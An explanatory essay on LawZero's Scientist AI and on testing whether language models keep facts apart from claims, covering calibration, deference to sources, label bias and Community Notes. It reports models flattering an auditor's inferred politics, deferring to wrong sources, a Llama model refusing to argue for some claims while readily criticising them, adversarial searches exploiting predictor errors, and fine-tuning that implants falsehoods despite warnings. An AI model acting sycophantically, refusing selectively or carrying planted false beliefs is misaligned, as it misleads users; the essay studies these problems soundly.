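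Rob Wiblin raised a different criticism in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said anyone could turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal. Bengio agreed, and he plans to build an agent in much this way. He said the danger is that a clever search for good actions will find the questions that the predictor gets wrong, just as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. His remedy is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This matters for any system that labels claims as true, because its average error rate on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how it will perform when somebody is searching for its mistakes.

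### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published much more theory than evidence. Its *Research* page lists no experiment with a trained Predictor or Explainer, but the page may be incomplete, since it leaves out the 2026 safety paper. The one experiment listed there used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This suggests that some information about a model's internal activity can show up in its answers. That is mildly encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, but a disturbance is much simpler to report than a belief.

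When LawZero launched in 2025, Bengio intended to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio and colleagues now say that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, because their guarantees rely on training with contextualized data. They still think that fine-tuning an existing model with their method could provide useful evidence. This would be far cheaper, but the model would already have learned from text in which facts and claims look alike.

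Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 employees by July 2026. Its immediate goal was a guardrail, a tool that checks the behaviour of other companies' models, and its managers hadn't decided what the final product would be. Patriquin describes Scientist AI as built on demonstrably true and false statements, with "the earth is flat" as an example of a false one. The dataset in the design contains no statements marked false, though the misunderstanding is natural.

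LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* in November 2026. The guardrail will estimate the probability that another system's action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. Theorems and instrument readings seldom settle whether an action will cause harm. If LawZero trains the guardrail as the paper describes, even this first product will depend on factual syntax working for subjects the model knows almost entirely from what people have said.

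## Testing whether a model keeps facts and claims apart

A guardrail is useful only if it answers questions about harm by assessing the harm itself rather than predicting what people would say about it. Developers can test for this before relying on a model, though most available tests check less than they seem to.

### The same content in two forms

The simplest test is to ask a model how likely a claim is to be true, and then how likely it is that someone has written it. The model should give "the Earth is flat" a probability near 0 and "somebody has posted that the Earth is flat" a probability near 1. This pair is too easy because most training text about the Earth's shape is correct. A better test set includes popular falsehoods and truths that hardly anyone has written down.

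| Content | Right answer as a fact | Right answer as "somebody has posted this" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| People use only 10 percent of their brains | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| 7,386 × 4,519 = 33,377,334 | Near 1 | Low |
| 7,386 × 4,519 = 33,377,344 | Near 0 | Low |

A model that judged statements by how often people write them would get the two middle rows wrong in the factual column.

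Bengio and colleagues suggest extending such pairs with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and consequences. If the Predictor gives "the harbour bridge is unsafe" a probability of 0.63, it should give about the same number to a paraphrase or a French translation, about 0.37 to "the harbour bridge is safe", and at least 0.63 to "at least one bridge in the city is unsafe". Reports of claims follow different rules, so "the columnist wrote that the bridge is unsafe" and "the mayor said that the bridge is safe" can both have a probability near 1. A program can run thousands of these checks with little effort because it needs no information about the bridge.

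For the same reason, passing these tests doesn't show that the answers are true. A model that took factual syntax to mean "well-informed people would agree" would pass them all.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing factual syntax on kinds of statement that the model has seen mostly as claims. For example, a developer could remove every certified record of the boiling points of organic compounds from the training data and leave in everything people wrote about them. After training, the developer asks for the boiling points in factual form and compares the answers with the withheld measurements. The test should include some compounds whose commonly quoted boiling point is wrong, because otherwise a model could pass by repeating what people say. The model may not be able to work out the right figure for those compounds, but it should at least be less sure of the quoted one if the sources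 conflict or the figure doesn't fit related compounds.

This is the most informative check, but it works only where there are measurements to withhold. A model could pass when tested on boiling points and still fail on whether a minister took a bribe.

### What a user believes and what is true

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues have already run a simpler version of the matched pairs on ordinary chatbots. Their test, KaBLE, turns 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half false, into 13,000 questions, which they gave to 24 models. Some questions ask whether a sentence is true. Others have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is yes whether X is true or false.

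Models released since May 2024 judged true and false sentences correctly about 91 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). But they were 34.3 percent less likely to confirm a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. Older models were 38.6 percent less likely. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou describes a user who says he believes that people use only 10 percent of their brains. When the user asks what fraction he believes people use, the chatbot tells him the 10 percent figure is a myth.

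When the belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that...", the gap nearly disappeared in the newer models. Their accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent for false beliefs, compared with 15.5 percent in the older models. This third-person result matters more for training data, since communication acts nearly always report what other people said. It also suggests that the newer models could separate belief from truth, but that something about a user's own mistake interfered.

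In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) learned more about this by putting the same 1,000 sentences to ten openly available models and replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions. The table shows how much more often the models confirmed the user's state of mind when the sentence was true.

| The user says | Accuracy on true sentences minus accuracy on false ones |
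|---|---|
| I vaguely remember that... | +50 points |
| I am certain that... | +49 points |
| I believe that... | +28 points |
| I seriously doubt that... | −14 points |

The reversal in the last row suggests that a model is checking whether the claim is true instead of answering the question about the user's belief. Such a model will say yes to "do I believe that Paris is the capital of France?" and no to "do I seriously doubt that Paris is the capital of France?" Both answers fit the facts about Paris, but the second contradicts what the user has just said about himself.

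The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In 43 percent of sampled answers, the models mainly checked whether the sentence was true. On false sentences, those answers were right 25 percent of the time, and the rest were right 76 percent of the time. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false sentences was 48.3 percent. It rose to 80.7 percent when Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to check facts, and fell to 37.2 percent with an instruction that required fact-checking. The models could mostly do the task, but they often checked facts instead.

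People might also stumble over "Do I believe that X?", because hardly anyone asks it. A high score alone would mean little, because the answer is in the user's first sentence, and a program that only compared the two sentences would get every item right without knowing any facts. Testers should also ask "Is it true that X?" about the same sentences. Nguyen and Salim did this when they made a model's answer depend less on the words of the claim. One model with 8 billion parameters then confirmed that the user held a false belief 71 percent of the time, up from 59, while its accuracy on whether the claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 percent. The other nine models improved little or not at all.

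### Advice from a source with a stated record

Communication acts name their sources so that a model can give each one the weight it deserves. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested whether models do this when the prompt states how often the source is correct. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then asked again, adding a sentence that said a source that is correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often each model switched to the source's answer on questions it had first answered correctly.

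| Model | Source said to be right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

It would be a mistake to read Gemma's 58.6 percent as gullibility. The model didn't know that the researchers had picked a wrong option, and a source that is right nine times in ten deserves a hearing. Bayes' rule says when to switch. Suppose there are K options, and the model gives its own answer a probability of p and divides the rest evenly among the others. The source is right with probability r, and when it is wrong it picks each wrong option equally often. After the source has spoken, the two answers have these weights:

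source's answer: r × (1 − p) ÷ (K − 1)

model's own answer: p × (1 − r) ÷ (K − 1)

The first is larger exactly when the source's accuracy, r, is higher than the model's own confidence, p. The model should switch in that case, however many options there are.

By this rule, Gemma was right to switch so often if it was less than 90 percent sure of 58.6 percent of its correct answers. That is believable, since it got only 59 percent of all the questions right without help. GPT-5.4 was right to switch so rarely only if it was more than 90 percent sure of about nine in ten of its correct answers. It got fewer than half the questions right, so it probably ignored some good advice. Qwen's results are hard to justify at all. In 27 percent of cases it followed a source that is usually wrong, and it followed a source that is usually right no more often.

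Ravikiran and Vohra turned off extended reasoning and did not measure confidence, so, as they point out, their results can't show how much trust was warranted. They also did not report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so the smallest figures may be noise. The wording of the sentence also had a large effect. The models followed it 41.1 percent of the time when it said that a subject expert had chosen the wrong option, compared with 12.5 percent when it said that most people had.

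In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured confidence directly by having small models answer each question hundreds of times, with and without a hint. The hint named an option and its supporter. In some versions the supporter was the user's dog, and one model wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition" in its reasoning.

They then replaced the dog with a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. On a question with four options, Bayes' rule says that a hint from a source with accuracy r should multiply the odds of the option it names by

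3r ÷ (1 − r)

At 25 percent, which is chance, this is 1 and the hint should change nothing. At 95 percent it is 57, and at 5 percent it is about 0.16, so the hint should count against the option. Going from 5 to 95 percent should therefore make the odds 361 times as high. On average they became 4.3 times as high in a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters and 1.5 times as high in a small Gemma model. (On the logarithmic scale that Guo and colleagues use, these are increases of 1.46 and 0.40, where Bayes' rule gives 5.89.)

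When the prompt said that a source was always wrong, both models moved towards the option it suggested, although they could have ruled that option out. They even moved slightly towards answers from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". A plain denial, "the answer is not (X)", did push them away from X, so they could use negative information when it was stated directly. But they did not infer from a source's bad record that they should doubt its answer. Perhaps naming an option makes a small model more likely to choose it, regardless of who names it.

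Larger models do better. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed a source's wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. They also found that a model that resists users' suggestions may resist trustworthy sources too. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so a low adoption rate doesn't by itself show that a model is careful. A model that rejected every suggestion would do well on a test that used only wrong ones, so testers need to include corrections that the model ought to accept.

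Even a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would show only that it can use a number it has been given. Training text seldom states that a forum is right 40 percent of the time, so a model has to estimate this from everything else it has read. A harder test would name real websites without giving any figures, then compare how much the model trusts each site with the accuracy found by checking a random sample of that site's claims.

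### Scoring probabilities

Many of these tests produce probabilities, and developers need a way to mark them. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple one in 1950. Count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, take the difference from the stated probability, square it, and average over all the statements. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives these ten answers in factual form:

| Statement | Probability | True? | Squared error |
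|---|---|---|---|
| 1241 × 123 = 152,643 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Acetone boils at about 56°C | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Human cells normally contain 46 chromosomes | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| People use only 10 percent of their brains | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| 1241 × 123 = 14,812 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| Human cells normally contain 48 chromosomes | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
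| Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| The Earth is flat | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there | 0.2 | Yes | 0.64 |

The errors add up to 1.6, so the Brier score is 0.16. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. If the model had said 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, its score would have been about 0.196, because the two confident mistakes would add more error than the eight confident successes would remove.

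This model is also perfectly calibrated. Of the five statements it rated 0.8, four are true, and of the five it rated 0.2, one is true. Its only two mistakes are giving 0.8 to a plausible-sounding myth and 0.2 to a truth that sounds wrong. A model that rated statements by how plausible they sound to most people could give the same answers. Calibration over a mixed set of questions can't detect such a model, because statements that sound right usually are. Testers have to give separate scores for popular misconceptions, surprising truths, and subjects that the model knows only from claims.

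Ten statements are far too few for a real test. A developer would need to check about 3,000 statements that the model rates above 0.999, and find all of them true, to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate for such statements is below 0.1 percent.

Testers can measure calibration only on claims that somebody can settle. Forecasts are useful because their outcomes eventually become known. A model can assign probabilities to next year's court verdicts and inspection reports now, and testers can score them when the year is over.

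### Checking the surrounding facts

A model can answer a question correctly every time and still be easily misled. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model had correctly answered Marcelo Viana, but it changed its answer after reading messages in which other AI systems agreed on Jacob Palis. Misleading context of this kind lowered its accuracy on the 995 questions from 100 to 33.8 percent.

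Xu and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised some answers without knowing much about the subject. They wrote about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts, and defined a score for neighbourhood consistency:

score = share right on the main question × (product of the shares right on the m related questions)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always names Viana, and answers four questions about his career correctly 100, 90, 90 and 40 percent of the time. The product of those four rates is 0.324, and the score is its fourth root, about 0.75. An ordinary average would be 0.8, because it penalises one low result less. As written, the formula gives zero if the model always gets even one of the related questions wrong, which seems too harsh.

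Answers with higher scores held up better under pressure, though some still failed. Xu and colleagues took answers that the model had gotten right every time and compared the 35 percent with the highest scores to the 35 percent with the lowest. Under pressure from other AI systems, accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the high-scoring group and 28.8 points in the low-scoring group. In a version of the model that reasons at length, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

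Made-up facts can also change how a model judges real ones. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models lists of 100 statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", as background to accept. The models then often rejected more than half of the true statements about real places, medicines or words that they had previously accepted. Familiar fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom from a children's cartoon, generally had less effect. Some of the models may have treated the questions as being about an imaginary world, which would be a reasonable interpretation.

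Testing neighbourhood consistency requires an answer key for the related questions as well as the original one. Disputed subjects have no answer key, and a tester who checked only whether the answers fit together would reward any consistent doctrine, even a false one.

### Reading a label and learning from it

The greatest weakness of most of these tests is that they put the important information in the prompt. A model can handle a label correctly in a prompt even if the same label has no effect on it during training.

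In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) showed how large the difference can be. They wrote documents reporting six falsehoods, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They added several sentences before and after each report to warn that the story was invented. They then asked a 397-billion-parameter model 50 questions about each falsehood and counted how often it answered as if the story were true.

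| What the model had seen | Answers that treated the falsehood as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| The documents with warnings, in fine-tuning | 88.6% |
| The documents without warnings, in fine-tuning | 92.4% |

The model understood the warnings when they appeared in a prompt, but they made almost no difference in training. A test that used only prompts would have missed this. In a smaller model, labels that called the stories fictional or gave them a 3 percent chance of being true were just as ineffective.

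The position of the warning mattered a great deal. When the documents said "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", with the denial inside the sentence, the model treated the falsehood as true in 0 percent of answers for one claim and 7 percent for another. A short communication act such as "marta_k wrote that the Earth is flat" also has its attribution inside the sentence. But when a program turns a long web page into a communication act by adding the site and date at the top, the result is much more like the warnings that failed. Mayne and colleagues think that models may have been trained on too few documents of this kind to learn how to use the labels, and that pretraining on many of them could help. Their small attempt at this gave mixed or negative results.

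Something similar may already happen with retracted scientific papers, which often stay online with a notice at the top. In rough early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model identified a paper as retracted when asked about the paper, but gave the paper's findings as fact when asked about the subject. Training on copies of the paper without the notice could also explain this.

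Testers therefore have to ask about things the model learned in training, preferably without mentioning the source or the label. Challenging the answers also helps. Slocum and colleagues found that a model given a false fact in its prompt used it in practical tasks about as readily as a model trained on it. When they told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the false fact, the prompted model dropped it much more often than the trained model did. However, Sutradhar and Roger warn that no test of behaviour can show whether a model believes a fact or has only learned to act on it.

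The most direct way to test contextualized training would be to invent claims, say 300 about obscure or imaginary places, and insert them in the corpus only as communication acts. Some would appear once and others as 1,000 copies of the same post, and their sources would be either usually right or usually wrong elsewhere in the corpus. After training, the developer would ask the model whether the source made each claim and whether the claim is true. The second answer should depend on how reliable the source is and hardly at all on the number of copies. The developer could also train a second model without the two written forms to measure how much of the result is due to the labels.

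## Finding and reducing human bias in the labels

A model could pass all these tests and still give a one-sided picture of the world, because people decide which facts to certify and how to word them. For example, supporters and opponents of nuclear power can both quote many true statements.

| Where bias can enter | Example |
|---|---|
| What people measure or check | Officials count deaths from accidents, but hardly anyone measures how much the neighbours of a reactor worry |
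| The wording of a claim | "Chernobyl killed about 30 people" is true of the first few months, and leaves out later cancers |
| The labellers | An opponent of nuclear power may accept a high estimate of those cancers more readily than a supporter |
| The threshold for certifying | Doctors recorded the early deaths, while the figure of up to 4,000 eventual deaths that UN agencies gave in 2005 is a projection |
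| The sources believed | Reactor operators and environmental groups often disagree about risks |
| The prior | Where data on very low doses of radiation are thin, the answer depends on how harmful one assumed them to be |

Choosing a threshold requires judging how serious mistakes would be, and even a strict threshold applied equally to everyone can favour one side. In this case, the 30 deaths would count as verified, while the 4,000 would remain a claim by the agencies.

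### A skewed set of true statements

Suppose supporters of nuclear power welcome 10,000 true statements, such as "coal kills far more people per unit of electricity", and opponents welcome another 10,000, such as "the Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3 opened about 14 years late". A developer certifies 90 percent of the first list and 60 percent of the second. The dataset then contains only true statements, but 9,000 of them please supporters and 6,000 please opponents, a split of 60 to 40. This could happen without any dishonesty if supporters' facts came more often from official counts and opponents' facts more often from news reports.

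Given the two rates, a model could correct for them, because 9,000 ÷ 0.9 and 6,000 ÷ 0.6 are both 10,000. But the rates can't be worked out from the certified statements alone, since a developer who certified half of 18,000 statements and half of 12,000 would also end up with 9,000 and 6,000. In principle, an ideal Predictor in the design by Bengio and colleagues would take into account how people chose the records, because the design has variables for which statements entered the dataset as well as for whether they are true. It would still need evidence about that choice, for example from communication acts that mention facts missing from the certified set.

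An even split is the right target only because this example starts with two equally long lists. If more of the facts supported one camp, forcing an even split would bias the dataset.

### Do truth datasets give models a political lean?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) carried out what appears to be the first direct test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models, which developers use to score answers when training chatbots, to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of truths and falsehoods: TruthfulQA, FEVER, the science questions in SciQ, and about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. For each dataset, they trained models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

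The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually wider in larger models.

The direction varied by topic. The table combines the models' overall lean with the adjustment that Fulay and colleagues estimated for each topic.

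| Topic | Statement with the higher score | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | Left-leaning | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left-leaning | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | Left-leaning | 0.11 |
| Climate change | Left-leaning | 0.07 |
| Taxation | Right-leaning | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right-leaning | 0.15 |

Fulay and colleagues checked whether political content in the truth datasets could explain the lean. They searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of each other dataset was political, and most of that was plainly factual. They removed this content before training, but the lean still appeared.

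Fulay and colleagues also tested whether writing style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" unusually often, a model could learn to give statements containing the word lower scores and appear to have a political view. They trained a simple program that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. For the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to the language models' scores. They left the cause of the lean open.

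### Where the lean might come from

The models may have had the lean before anyone trained them on truths. All 12 started from Pythia, a family of models pretrained on a text collection called the Pile. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, later sampled the Pile and found about 2.5 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. In the six training collections they studied, the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 6.3. The real imbalance may be larger, because the language models they used to classify the documents missed 41 percent of the left-leaning articles in a test set of news articles, but only 25 percent of the right-leaning ones.

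Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents were political. Still, across eight policy issues, the stance of the training data correlated at 0.88 with the stance of the models, and most models showed this stance before any later training. A correlation over eight issues can't establish the cause, but it makes pretraining a strong candidate. A simple test would be to train the same Pythia models on a different task, for example scoring grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones. If those models also scored left-leaning statements higher, the truth labels would not be the cause.

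Another explanation, which Hagendorff (2025) gives in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, is that the facts more often support one side. People on the far right more often deny climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines, so an honest model will contradict them more often. He also argues that training models to be harmless favours liberal values such as fairness over conservative ones such as loyalty and respect for authority. That second argument may well be right about chatbots, but it concerns values, so it can't show that the facts more often support the left.

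The argument about facts is sound for particular questions, such as whether people are warming the climate, but it fits the topic results poorly. The lean on labor unions, where much of the dispute is about policy, was more than three times as large as the lean on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strongest. Hagendorff also argues that the lean comes from training after pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with what Ceron and colleagues found.

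The apparent left lean could also come from the test statements. A language model, GPT-3.5, wrote them, and the two sides of a pair often differ in tone. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. A model that preferred hopeful sentences to complaints would appear to lean left. The right is usually in favour of the death penalty, which might explain why the lean reversed on that topic. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by writing a hopeful and a critical version of each position.

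Newer work confirms parts of the pattern but gives more reason to distrust the tests. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found, as Fulay and colleagues did, that larger models leaned further left. The language of the questions also changed the answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that chatbots moved much further right for a questioner who seemed conservative than left for one who seemed progressive. The paper's explanation is that chatbots already answer as if a left-leaning person were testing them. Some of the measured lean may therefore come from fitting answers to the questioner's presumed views.

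The experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows that a developer can't assume a model will be politically neutral just because its labels cover only uncontroversial facts. But it doesn't show that the labels were biased, because it has no comparison that separates biased labels from other possible causes of a model's political bias.

### How labellers' beliefs affect their labels

The clearest evidence that labellers' beliefs affect their labels comes from research on offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own views. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. The correlation for conservatism was −0.44. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, which is closer to how developers collect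 labels. The effects were weaker, and the effect of political leaning was no longer significant.

Whether a post is offensive depends partly on the reader, so we might hope for smaller effects when people judge whether a statement is true. *In Crowd Veritas* found no evidence that American crowd workers' own politics affected their ratings of truth. The speaker's party did affect them, as the workers rated statements from the Australian Labor Party as truer than they were, although few of them can have known much about Australian politics. Hiding the speaker's party from labellers would be an easy precaution. The finding about workers' own politics is encouraging but not conclusive, since Pew's survey found that respondents' own party affected how they sorted factual statements from opinions.

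Replacing people with a language model can introduce a different bias. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) asked the model Llama 3.1 to write passages for and against various claims, which a fact-checking system then used as evidence. The model refused to support some claims, including some about Donald Trump, but readily wrote criticism of the same ones. A system given only the criticism will tend to reject the claim. A developer could avoid this by discarding both passages whenever the model refuses to write one.

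### What "someone said it" leaves undecided

Contextualization avoids many of these problems. If an environmental group predicts 4,000 deaths and a reactor operator predicts 50, labellers don't have to choose between the predictions or reword them, and neither prediction has to meet a threshold to be included.

It doesn't remove the choice of certified facts, so the 60-to-40 set could arise in the same way. People also have to decide how to describe each source. "A researcher at an energy institute" and "a researcher at an institute funded by reactor builders" may describe the same person. Leaving out the funding hides a possible motive, while mentioning it for only one side makes that side look less trustworthy. A pipeline can at least record the same details for every source and always use a plain verb such as "wrote" rather than "admitted" or "alleged".

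People also choose which documents go into the training corpus. In the ideal version of Scientist AI, repeating an opinion gives it no extra weight, so an excess of left-leaning documents wouldn't necessarily bias the answers. But the corpus may leave out the best arguments for the less common side, and the model can't take into account evidence that isn't in its training data.

The effect of the prior is harder to see. A prior that favours theories with short descriptions usually halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of length. But length depends on the language used. Suppose two theories are equally long in one language, but one is 10 bits longer in another. Switching to the second language divides that theory's prior odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely under that theory as under the other, would make up for this. The choice of language therefore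 hardly matters on a subject with thousands of measurements, but it could decide the answer to a question about a private conversation.

Bengio and colleagues list the neutral construction of the prior and the dataset among the key assumptions of their safety argument. They mean only that the prior and the data serve purely as evidence about the world, and that nobody chose them to produce a particular effect when people use the system. They believe such a choice would be difficult to make deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident, and their analysis does not cover deliberate attempts. A dataset could fully satisfy this assumption and still favour nuclear power because deaths are easier to count than worries.

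They also require the data to become more informative as the dataset grows, until it reveals as much about causes as observation can. A 60-to-40 skew might stop mattering with unlimited data of this kind, but real datasets are finite.

### Mixed panels and recorded disagreement

When people have to label claims, the simplest way to reduce bias is to use labellers from different camps. Suppose supporters of a party rate its claims 10 points too high on a 100-point scale of truth, and opponents rate them 10 points too low. In a panel with equal numbers of each, these errors cancel. But if everybody also rates the claims 5 points too high because of a shared misconception, the average will be 5 points too high, however large the panel is.

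Allen and colleagues found that individual Democrats agreed with professional fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a group of 26 Democrats did not agree with them significantly more than a politically balanced group of 26. The average rating from a balanced group of at least 22 people who could see an article's publisher agreed with the professionals' average slightly more than the professionals agreed with one another. This comparison slightly favors the group, because averages contain less noise than single ratings. Ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

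Allen and colleagues also warn that the United States is a convenient case, because its two main camps are about the same size. A panel that mirrors a country's population could let a majority approve falsehoods about a small minority.

Averaging also hides how divided a panel was, so some researchers keep every label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which programs had to predict disagreement among annotators. In one item, somebody says "yeah i can believe that", and annotators had to decide whether it follows that the speaker agrees. Two said it does and two said it may or may not, so any single label would misrepresent them.

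In the four datasets, none of which concerned truth, programs could predict the spread of labels or the label that each annotator chose. In the test on irony, the best program was wrong about 28.9 percent of individual labels, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common label. It did better on the spread, where its predictions were an average distance of 0.42 from the real spread, compared with 0.52 for the simple guess. The most useful information was how each annotator had labelled other items. Age and gender added little for the winning team, though another team found nationality and ethnicity helpful. All the annotators in the test had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show that a program could predict a new annotator's labels.

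Recorded disagreement about truth labels is useful mainly as a warning that a claim may be ambiguous or hard to check. The share of people who call a statement true is not the probability that it is true. About a quarter of Americans in the 2012 survey got the question about the Earth and the Sun wrong, but that doesn't mean the probability that the Earth orbits the Sun is 0.75. A contextualized dataset could store each verdict as a communication act, such as "checker 12 rated this claim false on 3 March after reading these two documents". The model could then learn how reliable each checker is.

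### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, goes further than a balanced panel by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X then fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

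The system infers raters' positions from who agrees with whom, without data on which party they support. It publishes a note if the note's own helpfulness is at least 0.40. Suppose 80 percent of raters belong to camp A, with position +1, and the rest to camp B, with position −1. All raters are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.3.

| | Camp A finds it helpful | Camp B finds it helpful | All raters | Note's position | Note's helpfulness |
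|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Second note | 80% | 70% | 78% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A simple vote slightly favours the first note, but the formula attributes most of its support to camp A's politics and publishes only the second. (The real system also pulls estimates towards zero when there are few ratings.)

X replaced a simple vote with this rule in February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after. After the change, raters split less neatly into two opposing groups, although they rated one another's notes negatively more often. The new rule also left more notes undecided. Independent evaluators rated later notes higher than earlier ones, but with 80 notes sampled from each period, the difference could easily be due to chance.

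Less division among raters isn't always a good sign, because they may be conforming. Later in 2022, X began to reward raters whose ratings matched the final outcome, and new users had to earn enough of this credit before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that raters in the minority camp then moved towards the majority, and that controversial posts received relatively fewer notes. The researchers propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the system allows for their usual views. This would let consistent dissenters keep their influence, but it could also give a lot of weight to someone who is consistently wrong. The method predicted new ratings better than X's own.

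The formula also accounts for only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 213 million ratings and found a second division, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on the second division, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been rejected because they were less helpful. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) points out that X developed and tested the system on American politics, so a single left-right division may fit other countries even less well.

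Even when both camps must agree on corrections, one camp can be corrected more often than the other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, found that Republicans had written two-thirds of the posts that Community Notes flagged as misleading. That count could partly reflect how much each side posts. But raters from across the political spectrum also accepted a larger share of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts, 10 percent compared with 7 percent for Democrats'. Fact-checkers' politics can't explain this, because no fact-checkers were involved.

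The rule's main weakness as a source of training labels is that it rejects many true claims. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that 74 percent of accurate notes about election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear. A developer who certified only what both camps accept would leave out many truths that one camp dislikes, and could end up with another skewed set of true statements. Organised groups can also block notes. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), 5 to 20 percent of raters acting in bad faith were enough to ruin the results. Recording agreement across camps as one piece of evidence about a claim would be safer than making it the test for certification.

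### Open records and rival labels

Andreou and Sirivianos could find the second division because X publishes its code and its ratings. Their calculation took about three hours on a single graphics processor. Outsiders could run similar checks on training data if its developer published the labelling rules, the evidence behind each label and an anonymous code for each labeller.

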